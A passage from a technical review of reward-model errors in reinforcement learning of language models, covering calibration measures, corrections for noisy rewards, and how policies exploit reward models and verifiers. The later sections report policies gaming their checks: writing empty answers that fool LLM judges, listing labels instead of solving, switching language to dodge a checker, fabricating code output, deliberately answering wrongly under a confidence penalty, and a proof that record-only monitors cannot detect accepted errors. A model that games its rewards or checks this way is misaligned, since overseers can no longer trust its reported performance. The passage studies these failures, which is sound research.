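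Corrections have helped most when the errors match the corrections' assumptions. Gupta and Joshi report that when a checker rejected right answers because of their format, the forward correction raised a policy's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, it raised the score obtained with rule-based rewards by 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models from labelled examples, and their correction added up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming. But they trained without clipping, and restoring it in a short test improved the uncorrected policy by about six points, so ordinary GRPO might provide some of the benefit.

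Neither correction is designed for wrong answer keys. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true error rates for a dataset in which half of the labels were wrong, and it did not consistently improve on plain GRPO. The average error rate doesn't fit any individual question, since questions with clean labels need no correction and those with wrong labels have a negative J, so no single set of weights can fix both. Policies trained on the uncorrected database queries with the forward correction still scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on the corrected queries. For one large model, the forward correction did significantly worse than plain GRPO.

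A developer using a reward model like MemReward's could estimate both error rates from labelled validation questions, but would have to choose between one correction for all subjects and a separate one for each. A single J of 0.6 would be too low for grade-school mathematics and too high for programming. Separate values would multiply programming rewards by about 3.4 and mathematics rewards by 1.4, giving the most weight to the subject with the least reliable predictions.

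## When predicted probabilities do not match the facts

The corrections for known error rates treat a predicted reward as a yes-or-no verdict, but most reward models trained on right-or-wrong labels first output a probability. A model can rank rollouts correctly even when its probabilities are far from accurate. Whether this harms training depends on how the algorithm turns the probabilities into rewards.

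### Measuring calibration

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right rollout and 0 for a wrong one. For n rollouts with predictions p and outcomes y,

Brier score = [(p_1 − y_1)² + … + (p_n − y_n)²] / n

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the rollouts into bins by their predicted probability, for example 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. It takes the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the share of rollouts that were right, then averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

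ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |average prediction in bin b − share right in bin b|

Researchers often measure ranking with a third number, AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose three reward models score the same ten rollouts. Four of the first five rollouts are right, and one of the last five is.

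| Reward model | Score for the first five | Score for the last five | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.251 | 0.275 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.50 |

A and B rank the rollouts identically, but B's scores are much too high. C gives every rollout a score of 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated because half of the ten are right, but doesn't separate right rollouts from wrong ones. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) warns that ECE can reward this kind of collapse to a single average score. The Brier score penalizes it, but is almost the same here for B, which is poorly calibrated, and C, which can't rank. A developer therefore needs at least one measure of calibration and one of ranking.

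MemReward's network ranks rollouts well. Luo and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.917 on validation rollouts, ranging from 0.72 on the HumanEval+ programming tasks to 0.95 on GSM8K. They report neither a Brier score nor an ECE, so it is unknown whether 70% of the rollouts the network scores at 0.7 are correct.

### What GRPO cancels

Because GRPO standardises the rewards within each group, some calibration errors have no effect on training. Suppose four rollouts for one question have probabilities 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 of being correct. The table shows their advantages under accurate scores and under several distorted ones.

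| Rewards given to the four rollouts | Advantages |
|---|---|
| Accurate scores: 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Halved, then raised by 0.55: 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Unevenly stretched: 0.98, 0.96, 0.93, 0.30 | +0.66, +0.59, +0.48, −1.73 |
| Accurate scores with a threshold of 0.5: 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Halved and raised scores with a threshold of 0.5: 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

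The policy learns exactly the same thing from the badly calibrated scores in the second row as it would from accurate ones, but only if the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO and RLOO do not, so halving the scores also halves the update, and questions with compressed scores have less influence on training.

The uneven stretch in the third row preserves the order of the rollouts, and therefore the AUROC, but it changes the gaps between their scores. The third rollout, which is more likely wrong than right, now gets a positive advantage because its score is close to the top two. With a threshold, a calibration error can remove the training signal altogether, as in the last row.

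Combining predicted and gold rewards within one group causes a different problem, because only the predicted ones are distorted. Suppose a person checks two of four rollouts and gives one a reward of 1 and the other 0. A reward model scores the remaining two, giving 0.8 to the right one and 0.2 to the wrong one. The unchecked wrong rollout gets an advantage of −0.73. If the reward model is overoptimistic and gives 0.9 and 0.6 instead, that advantage shrinks to −0.06, and the wrong rollout goes almost uncorrected because nobody checked it. MemReward avoids this by giving all the rollouts for a question the same kind of reward. However, it uses a threshold of 0.5, so its rewards depend on the network's calibration around that value.

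### When the share of right rollouts changes

MemReward's network learned from the initial policy's rollouts, about 24% of which were correct. If reinforcement learning works, the share of correct rollouts rises, and predicted probabilities that were accurate at the start become too low.

The size of the error follows from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply to odds, the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. Before the network reads a rollout, the odds are 0.24/0.76, or 0.32. A score of 0.30 corresponds to odds of 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. The text of the rollout has therefore multiplied the odds by about 1.36, which means that such text is 1.36 times as common among right rollouts as among wrong ones. If 75% of the policy's rollouts are right later in training, the starting odds are 0.75/0.25, or 3. The same text now gives odds of 3 × 1.36 = 4.07, or a probability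 of about 0.80. In general,

new odds = old odds × (new starting odds / old starting odds)

Here the last factor is 9.5, so a rollout is more likely correct than incorrect if its score exceeds about 0.10. With the threshold still at 0.5, the network rejects every rollout that scores between 0.10 and 0.50, although most of them are correct.

The correction raises every score by the same rule, so it does not change the rankings. If the network's error rates stay the same, J, the difference between the acceptance rates of right and wrong rollouts, stays at about 0.6, and the average update still favours right answers. But the mix of errors changes with the share of rollouts that are right. When 24% of rollouts are right, false negatives and false positives each make up about 7% of all rollouts. When 75% are right, false negatives make up 22% and false positives 2%.

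The calculation assumes that correct rollouts still look like earlier correct ones, and likewise for incorrect rollouts. This assumption fails when the policy learns a new style of reasoning.

### MemReward's accuracy during training

MemReward's network classified 83.8% of rollouts correctly on its test set. Its accuracy was lower during reinforcement learning: 74.9% in the first third of the 410 steps, 76.1% in the second and 77.3% in the last. Luo and colleagues present these figures as evidence that the network stays reliable. Its accuracy did not deteriorate over the run, but the figures do not explain why it was six to nine points lower than on the test set.

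A higher share of correct rollouts in training could account for the drop in accuracy. The validation figures imply that the network accepted about 70% of correct rollouts and rejected about 91% of wrong ones. If 75% of the training rollouts were correct, the network's accuracy would be 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.91, or about 76%, which is in the middle of the reported range. A share of 75% is plausible, since the trained policy answered 77% of test questions correctly.

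But the same calculation predicts that accuracy should fall as the policy improves, and accuracy rose instead. With fixed error rates, the share of correct rollouts would have to fall from about 78% in the first third of training to about 67% in the last to produce the reported figures. The result with a lower threshold also counts against this explanation. If the scores had become too low, a threshold of 0.3 should have helped, but it produced a worse policy than 0.5. Luo and colleagues attribute this to additional false positives. The lower threshold may have done harm early in training, when the scores were still accurate, and helped later.

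The error rates may also have changed. The network's success across subjects suggests that many early rollouts were wrong because they lacked a properly marked answer, which would have made them easy to reject. Once the policy had learned to finish its answers, the remaining wrong rollouts would have looked much more like right ones. If 75% of rollouts were then right, and the network accepted 85% of those but rejected only 50% of the wrong ones, its accuracy would still be about 76%, but J would have fallen from about 0.6 to 0.35.

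Luo and colleagues do not report what share of rollouts were correct during training or how the errors split between false positives and false negatives, so the accuracy figures cannot settle the question. The figures are not even clear evidence that the network was useful at that stage, because if 75% of rollouts were correct, accepting every rollout would have been 75% accurate.

A developer using such a method could track the changing share of correct rollouts using labels it already has. In MemReward, about a fifth of the 128 questions in each step have gold labels, which gives roughly 200 rollouts per step with known results. The developer could use the success rate of these rollouts as the new starting odds when correcting the predicted probabilities, as long as the policy does about equally well on labelled and unlabelled questions. Luo and colleagues did not test such a correction.

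### Overoptimistic process reward models

Most research on the calibration of reward models concerns process reward models that predict whether an unfinished solution will succeed. The true chance of success depends on which language model finishes the solution, but the reward model usually gives the same score whether a strong or a weak model will finish it.

Park and colleagues measured the resulting errors for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one of the best small open process reward models. They had six language models write solutions. They then estimated the true chance of success after each step from sampled continuations, as *Math-Shepherd* did, and the model that wrote each solution also wrote its continuations.

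The reward model's scores were mostly too high, especially for weak language models and hard problems. Averaged over the six language models, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.17 on MATH-500 and 0.38 on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. Almost all the error on AIME was overestimation. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, overestimates accounted for 0.402 of the Brier score of 0.414.

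To correct the scores, Park and colleagues used quantile regression, which predicts a range of plausible success rates. They replaced the reward model's final layer with one that outputs several numbers, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. The true success rate should fall below the 10% quantile only one time in ten. For a quantile β, a true success rate p and a prediction r, the loss is

loss = β · max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) · max(0, r − p)

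If β is 0.1 and the true rate is 0.3, a prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, while a prediction of 0.1 has a loss of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as much as an underestimate of the same size, which pushes this output towards a conservative lower bound.

The new layer was trained on solutions to 500 problems from the MATH training set. Average ECE, measured with the 50% quantile, fell to 0.11 on MATH-500 and to 0.07 on AIME, although the training set contained no AIME problems. Standard methods such as temperature scaling, which apply the same correction to every score, often failed on AIME because they cannot adjust for the question or the step.

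Some of the improvement on AIME is less impressive than it looks. The smallest language model, Llama-3.2-1B, solved only 0.4% of the problems, so a reward model could reach nearly perfect calibration by predicting failure every time. The reward model's ECE for this language model fell from 0.236 to 0.004, but the average error was still 0.13 when Park and colleagues weighted every bin equally, which gives more weight to the few higher predicted probabilities.

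They used the corrected scores to decide how many solutions a language model should write for each question before the reward model picks the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, reaching at least one success with probability C takes about

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

attempts. For p = 0.3 and C = 0.99, that is 13. If the reward model wrongly puts p at 0.8, the formula gives only 3 attempts, and the real chance of a success is 66% instead of 99%. With uncorrected scores, this method stopped after about one attempt per question on MATH-500 and so gained nothing. With corrected scores, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 83.7% using 23% of the maximum of 64 attempts, compared with 85.4% for all 64 and 79.9% for a single attempt.

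These experiments concern the selection of finished answers, and Park and colleagues did not train a policy on the corrected scores. They point out that choosing the best of several answers does not require calibration, since only the order of the scores matters. Much of the overoptimism they found would probably also do little harm under GRPO, because an error shared by all the rollouts for a question cancels. Overoptimism would matter if the scores were compared with a fixed threshold, or if the reward model overrated some rollouts for a question more than others. Their figures do not separate shared errors from uneven ones.

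### Newer corrections

Quantile regression has two weaknesses. The developer must choose the quantiles before training, and because the loss treats each one separately, the predicted 90% quantile can be lower than the predicted 50% quantile, which is impossible for real quantiles. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids both problems with optimal transport, a method for turning one probability distribution into another with the least total movement. For numbers on a line, the least movement comes from pairing the lowest values with the lowest and the highest with the highest. The resulting curve never falls, and a developer can read any quantile from it after training.

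With the same process reward model and six language models, this method reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 69.5% on MATH-500 and 51.6% on AIME. The paper's own version of quantile regression reduced it by 47.1% and 25.2%. The MATH-500 figures include questions used in training, so the AIME figures are better evidence.

Even there, the comparison is weak evidence about Park and colleagues' method, because the two papers must have measured ECE differently. On AIME, the uncorrected reward model's ECE was 0.66 in Ma and colleagues' paper and 0.38 in Park and colleagues'. Optimal transport left an average ECE of 0.32, far above the 0.07 that Park and colleagues report for quantile regression. Ma and colleagues note that their correction depends on how well the original reward model ranks solutions. With a second reward model, ReasonEval-7B, the correction worsened one language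 model's Brier score on MATH-500 from 0.143 to 0.216. They too tested only answer selection.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, divide a process reward model's error into two parts:

score − true chance for the current model = (score − true chance for the model that made the labels) + (true chance for the model that made the labels − true chance for the current model)

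Suppose a reward model scores an unfinished solution at 0.75. The strong model whose continuations provided the training labels would finish the solution correctly 70% of the time, and the weaker model now using the reward model would do so 40% of the time. Of the total error of 0.35, 0.05 comes from imperfect learning and 0.30 from the change of model. More labels from the strong model could reduce only the 0.05.

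BayesianPRM gives one reward model several output layers, each with its own prediction. A small network estimates which predictions are most reliable for a given solution and gives those more weight. A second step multiplies each weight by e^(−r/β), where r is the prediction and β is a constant, so lower predictions count for more. For example, if two equally reliable predictions are 0.8 and 0.4 and β is 0.2, the weights become 0.12 and 0.88, and the final score is 0.45 instead of 0.60.

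On four benchmarks that combine images and text, BayesianPRM reduced average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.257 to 0.186. When the reward model chose among 16 answers, accuracy rose from 54.96% to 56.50%, while majority voting reached 54.32%. Qiao and colleagues found that removing either step made both results worse.

This is again a test of answer selection. The second step lowers scores that are too high, but in reinforcement learning the reward model's scores could become too low, as in the base-rate calculation, because a policy that improves during training may become better at finishing solutions than the model that made the labels. Lowering the scores further would then increase the error.

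### Whether training makes the policy overconfident

If the policy's confidence in its own answers were well calibrated, it could supply missing rewards without a reward model. MemReward's self-training baseline used this approach and failed, and Luo and colleagues concluded that the policy's confidence was too poorly calibrated to provide reliable rewards.

Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards may make this worse, since it does not reward the policy for expressing doubt. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems. The policy's average confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to its own words, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They argue that the objective causes this rise, because a policy earns the highest reward by putting all its probability on one correct answer. Their argument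 shows only that such a policy is among the best, since one that spreads its probability over several correct answers earns the same reward.

Rising confidence is overconfidence only if accuracy does not rise with it, and the evidence on this is mixed. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks for confidence calculated from word probabilities and confidence the policy states as a number.

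| Policy and type of confidence | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, word probabilities | 49.0 | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| After GRPO, word probabilities | 60.4 | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Before training, stated | 46.4 | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| After GRPO, stated | 57.4 | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

ECE improved for both word probabilities and stated confidence. Overconfidence, measured only over bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, got worse for word probabilities and better for stated confidence. The overconfidence figures do not fit the published formula, which sums only some of the terms in ECE and so can never exceed it. They may be averages over the overconfident bins alone, which could rise even as fewer answers fell into those bins. AUROC deteriorated most clearly, and after training the policy's stated confidence hardly distinguished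 its right answers from its wrong ones.

Despite its title, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) found no clear rise in calibration error after rewarding Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and using confident language. After 750 steps, ECE on 1,000 multiple-choice questions had risen from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.38). The model may have learned little from the reward, since it tended to correct the planted answers before training and Sahoo describes the training as shallow.

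### Rewarding honest confidence

Several methods ask the policy to state its confidence after each answer and reward it for both correct answers and accurate confidence. A simple version subtracts a Brier penalty, weighted by k, from the correctness reward. If the policy states a confidence c, a right answer earns 1 − k(1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −kc².

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the weight k matters a great deal. Suppose the policy has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly and accurately states its confidence as 0.3. With k = 1, its average reward is 0.3 × 0.51 − 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.09. With k = 2, it is 0.3 × 0.02 − 0.7 × 0.18 = −0.12. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0 in both cases. With k = 2, the policy therefore earns more by deliberately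 answering wrongly whenever its chance of answering correctly is below 50%.

The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy after training with each reward. The question-answering set is a version of HotpotQA from which the researchers removed some of the source texts needed to answer the questions.

| Reward | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 41.9 | 62.7 | 21.0 |
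| Right answers and Brier term, k = 1 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 20.3 |
| Right answers and Brier term, k = 2 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 9.6 |
| Brier term alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With k = 2, the policy lost more than half of its accuracy on hard HotpotQA questions but only about a sixth on easy ones, which fits the prediction that it would give up where it was likely to fail. Some policies answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same reward caused almost no loss on another mathematics set, BigMath, so the incentive to give up does not always take effect. Rewarding only right answers produced the most overconfident policies, while k = 1 produced well-calibrated policies on BigMath with little loss of accuracy. The tests used small models, with up to about 4 billion parameters.

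Ma, Wen and colleagues report a larger loss of accuracy from the same combined reward. It lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 40.0% to 32.8%, although the average loss over five benchmarks was only 0.9 points when the GRPO policy also had to state its confidence. They attribute the loss to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. In an overconfident policy, updates that raise accuracy also tend to raise confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it.

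The DCPO method gives the answer and the stated confidence separate rewards and applies each reward only to the words it concerns. The confidence target is a weighted average of the rollout's own result and the success rate of its group. If six of eight rollouts are right and the two parts are weighted equally, the target is 0.875 for a right rollout and 0.375 for a wrong one. Accuracy averaged 60.8%, about the same as with GRPO, and the ECE of the stated confidence was 0.128, compared with 0.372 for GRPO.

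Tan and colleagues object that DCPO's reward, which falls in proportion to the distance from the target, does not always favour honesty. Suppose 70% of the rollouts for a question are right and the policy cannot tell which. With equal weights, the target is 0.85 for right rollouts and 0.35 for wrong ones. The policy then earns the most by always stating 0.85 instead of the honest 0.7, because 0.85 is the target more often. DCPO's low ECE suggests that the problem was limited in practice.

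All these rewards compare the policy's confidence with a label for its answer, and Tan and colleagues warn that errors in the labels can carry over into the confidence. With predicted labels, the policy would learn to state how likely the reward model is to accept an answer. If 75% of answers were right and the reward model had the error rates implied by MemReward's validation figures, it would accept only 55% of them. A policy that matched its confidence to those labels would be underconfident by 20 percentage points.

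## How a policy learns to exploit its reward model

Random errors in the rewards mostly slow training, but errors that follow a pattern can do more damage because the policy can learn the pattern.

Suppose a reward model accepts every right answer, but also any wrong answer that ends with a confident summary. Of the policy's first 100 rollouts, 20 are right and 80 are wrong, and 4 of the wrong ones end with such a summary. The false positive rate is 4/80, or 5%. The update makes all 24 accepted rollouts more likely, including the four wrong ones. Later, 40 of 100 rollouts might be right, 30 wrong with a summary and 30 wrong without one. The reward model hasn't changed, but its false positive rate is now 30/60, or 50%. As the policy writes these summaries more often, they are rewarded more often, and the next updates reinforce them more. Once every rollout ends with one, all rewards are equal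 and give GRPO no training signal.

### Overoptimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of this effect, in reward models trained on comparisons. Human labels would have cost too much for so many measurements, so the researchers replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its score as the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against the smaller models and tracked the gold reward.

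They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. To measure how far each method had moved from the initial policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers the new policy gives. If each of those answers is ten times as probable as before, the divergence is log 10, or 2.3. For best-of-n sampling, it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold reward R followed these curves:

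best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

The initial policy scores 0. The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α sets the early gain and β determines how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n, with a gold reward of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gold reward of β · e^(α/β − 1).

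For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-n reaches its peak gold reward of 1.25 at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers per question. With 60,000 answers, d is 3.16 and the gold reward falls to 1.16. In reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold reward peaks at 1.79 when d = 4.48 and is back to zero at d = 12.2.

The predicted reward kept rising after the gold reward had peaked, so it did not reveal the decline. Gao and colleagues give the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as an example. From ten attempts, a small reward model picked "A sponge", with a predicted reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. From 100 attempts, it picked a sentence about a tornado, and the predicted reward rose to 0.90 while the gold reward fell to −0.34. But individual questions do not follow the overall curve exactly. From 30,000 attempts, the reward model picked an answer about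 a pothole with a higher gold reward than the sponge.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β and so were harder to exploit. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely improved on chance, and training on the same comparisons four times did not help. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold reward at almost the same distance from the initial policy as the smaller one. The usual penalty for moving away from the initial policy worked like stopping training early. It did not raise the gold reward at any given distance, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

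Random noise in the predicted reward cannot explain the decline. If the predicted reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0, then

expected gold reward = predicted reward × gold variance / (gold variance + noise variance)

If the gold reward and the reward model's error have equal variances, an answer with a predicted reward of 2 has an expected gold reward of 1. Half of the predicted gain is error, but the expected gold reward still rises with the predicted reward. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in gold reward to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, for which rules of thumb such as favouring length stop working.

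*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these results to methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. Removing the separate reward model therefore does not prevent overoptimisation, and correcting for answer length did not prevent it either.

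Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the gold rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K,

gain in gold reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

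where σ is the standard deviation of the gold rewards and p is the share of all possible answers that are candidates for a given question. If p is 1 and K is unlimited, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ, and a million allow 5.4σ. The distance a policy can usefully move grows just as slowly. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, smaller reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, while one based on √M explained 80.3%. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for sharply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The researchers only selected or reweighted answers that a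 fixed policy had already written. In their theory, the gain also levels off rather than declining when the reward model makes the best possible use of its comparisons.

### When training reward and correctness diverge

The same divergence can occur when a model judges answers as right or wrong, even if it has the reference answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems and compared several verifiers. One used only rules. Others added a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, with or without fine-tuning for verification, that reasoned in writing about each answer the rules had rejected. On a fixed set of such answers, fine-tuning raised the share of right answers the model recognised from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were correct from 68% to 73%.

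To check the rewards, Huang and colleagues regularly had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions. GPT-4o had agreed closely with human graders in a separate test. With the fine-tuned verifier, the training reward rose sharply after about 450 steps, but GPT-4o's grades did not, and they fell steeply toward the end of the run. Accuracy on the benchmarks eventually collapsed as well. With the rules alone, or with the model that had not been fine-tuned, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades.

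Policies rewarded by rules alone averaged 55.0% on six benchmarks at their best checkpoints. Adding the original model as a verifier raised the average to 57.3%, but adding the fine-tuned model raised it only to 55.6%, even though the fine-tuned model was the more accurate verifier. Language model judges often approve answers with no real content, and the policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier had learned to produce such answers.

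Rules resisted exploitation here because they compare the final answer with the right one, but a rule that checks something else can be exploited. In one kind of logic task, the policy has to work out a general rule from labelled examples, but the program checks only whether its answer gives every example the right label. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes how policies list the labels instead of working out the general rule. According to Gupta and Joshi, one model did this on up to 74% of hard tasks, and in training the reward began to diverge from true performance at about step 250.

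Policies can also fool a separate judge used for evaluation. Gupta and Joshi report that when the judge supplying the rewards did not reason in writing, policies exploited it at every size. When it did reason, the policies learned to write answers that also fooled the supposedly more trustworthy judge used to evaluate them. One policy won 89.6% of its creative writing comparisons this way. If the two judges share a weakness, both can give rising scores while the answers get worse.

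Scoring each step of a rollout does not prevent exploitation either. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy with GRPO against a process reward model and then rephrased the policy's responses. Gupta and Joshi report that the rephrasing removed 43% of the gain in reward. Some of the loss might have occurred even with sound solutions, if the rephrased text was less familiar to the reward model, but a score for the logic of a step should change little when only the wording changes.

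One process reward model in the study had withstood attacks that used its gradients to search for weaknesses, but the policy still exploited it during reinforcement learning. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi list, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's score on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2% when a process reward model supplied the reward for whole solutions.

### Which errors a policy exploits

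In natural reward models, it is hard to tell which error caused a failure. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues therefore planted errors in a perfect checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With the perfect checker, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90% in 500 steps. The table shows the effects of several planted errors.

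| Planted error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Delay, then nearly full accuracy |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right number | Plateau below full accuracy |
| Accepts any answer that contains a certain polite opening | Plateau below full accuracy |
| Accepts any answer that names a certain programming language | Collapse to almost zero |

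The policies learned to avoid the checker's false negatives. When the checker rejected correct answers in English, Qwen switched to Chinese. OLMo added repetitive text that confused the language detector. The policies still learned to do the sums, even though the checker rejected almost every correct answer at the start.

False positives did lasting harm. When the checker accepted approximate answers, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every rollout then earned a reward, so the reward no longer pushed the policy toward more precise answers. The two planted words led to different results because the policy solved problems differently with each. After the polite opening, it still did the arithmetic properly, but when it mentioned the programming language, it wrote code, could not run it, and made up the output. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy ended at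 64.3% with the polite opening and 0.6% with the programming language, compared with 85.6% with the perfect checker.

Egashira and colleagues express this difference as a conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the rollouts that contain a pattern. Suppose two of eight rollouts are right, each with an advantage of +1.73, and six are wrong, each with −0.58. If one right rollout and one wrong rollout contain the pattern, its conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58)/2, or about +0.58. If only wrong rollouts contain it, its conditional advantage is −0.58.

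When the experiment was repeated with many three-token patterns, common patterns with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common patterns with a positive one usually led to a plateau. Rare patterns with a positive conditional advantage could still spread, because training on right answers also made these patterns more common. Rare patterns with a negative one tended to disappear before the policy had produced them often enough to benefit.

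The overall error rate predicted these results poorly. In one test, the checker accepted approximate answers that erred in only one direction, either too high or too low. It made fewer errors than when it accepted both, but the policy did worse, apparently because the rewards pushed it steadily in that direction. J has the same limitation if it is measured only before training, because it doesn't show which errors will become more common during training.

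### When accepted errors take over

Training can make wrong answers that the reward model accepts more common without increasing their ratio to right answers. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from the known result that, with a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal policy multiplies the original probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, e^(1/β), relative to rejected ones. Suppose 20% of a policy's answers are right, 5% are wrong but accepted, and 75% are rejected. With β = 0.5, the factor is 7.4, and the shares become 57%, 14% and 29%. Accepted errors have nearly tripled, but there are still four right answers for each of them.

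Actual training proceeds in small steps and can change this ratio. For two accepted answers to the same question, the update favours the one that is already more common. In a policy with separate parameters for each question, the logarithm of their ratio changes in proportion to

(probability of answer 1 − probability of answer 2) × (1 − share of rollouts accepted)

When the reward model accepts both the right answer and a wrong one, training widens the lead of whichever starts out more probable, whether that is the right answer at 20% against the wrong one at 5%, or the reverse. This helps explain why the initial frequency of a planted error mattered so much.

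Moya and colleagues derive a more general condition. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts all right answers and some wrong ones. If the share of rollouts it accepts rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while the share of accepted rollouts that are wrong rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward rises, but the share of right answers falls from 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

For each group of answers, there is an average direction in which the parameters must move to make that group more likely. If s_H is this direction for accepted errors, s_G for right answers and s_N for rejected answers, then q grows when

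(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · |s_H − s_G|² > 0

The first term is positive when the changes that favour right answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over right answers. It can also be negative, which pushes q down. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q. If the first term is −0.3 and |s_H − s_G|² is 1, then q, the share of accepted answers that are errors, falls when it is below 30% and rises when it is above. The directions change during training, so this threshold moves, and q can stop rising.

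Moya and colleagues also prove that the problem cannot be detected from the training record alone. Two runs could have the same record of questions, rollouts and rewards even if every accepted answer is right in one run and a tenth are wrong in the other. A monitor that uses only the record must raise an alarm in both runs or in neither. Detecting the errors requires other information about which answers are correct. Moya and colleagues get this information by auditing some of the accepted answers, and Huang and colleagues get it from GPT-4o.

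Because a language model uses the same parameters for every question, an error on one question can also spread to others. Li and colleagues studied this in a model with about 100,000 parameters, small enough to calculate the probability of every possible answer. The model had to answer 64 single-digit multiplication questions, and for each one the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong number. They varied how many questions shared the same wrong number but kept the number of accepted errors constant.

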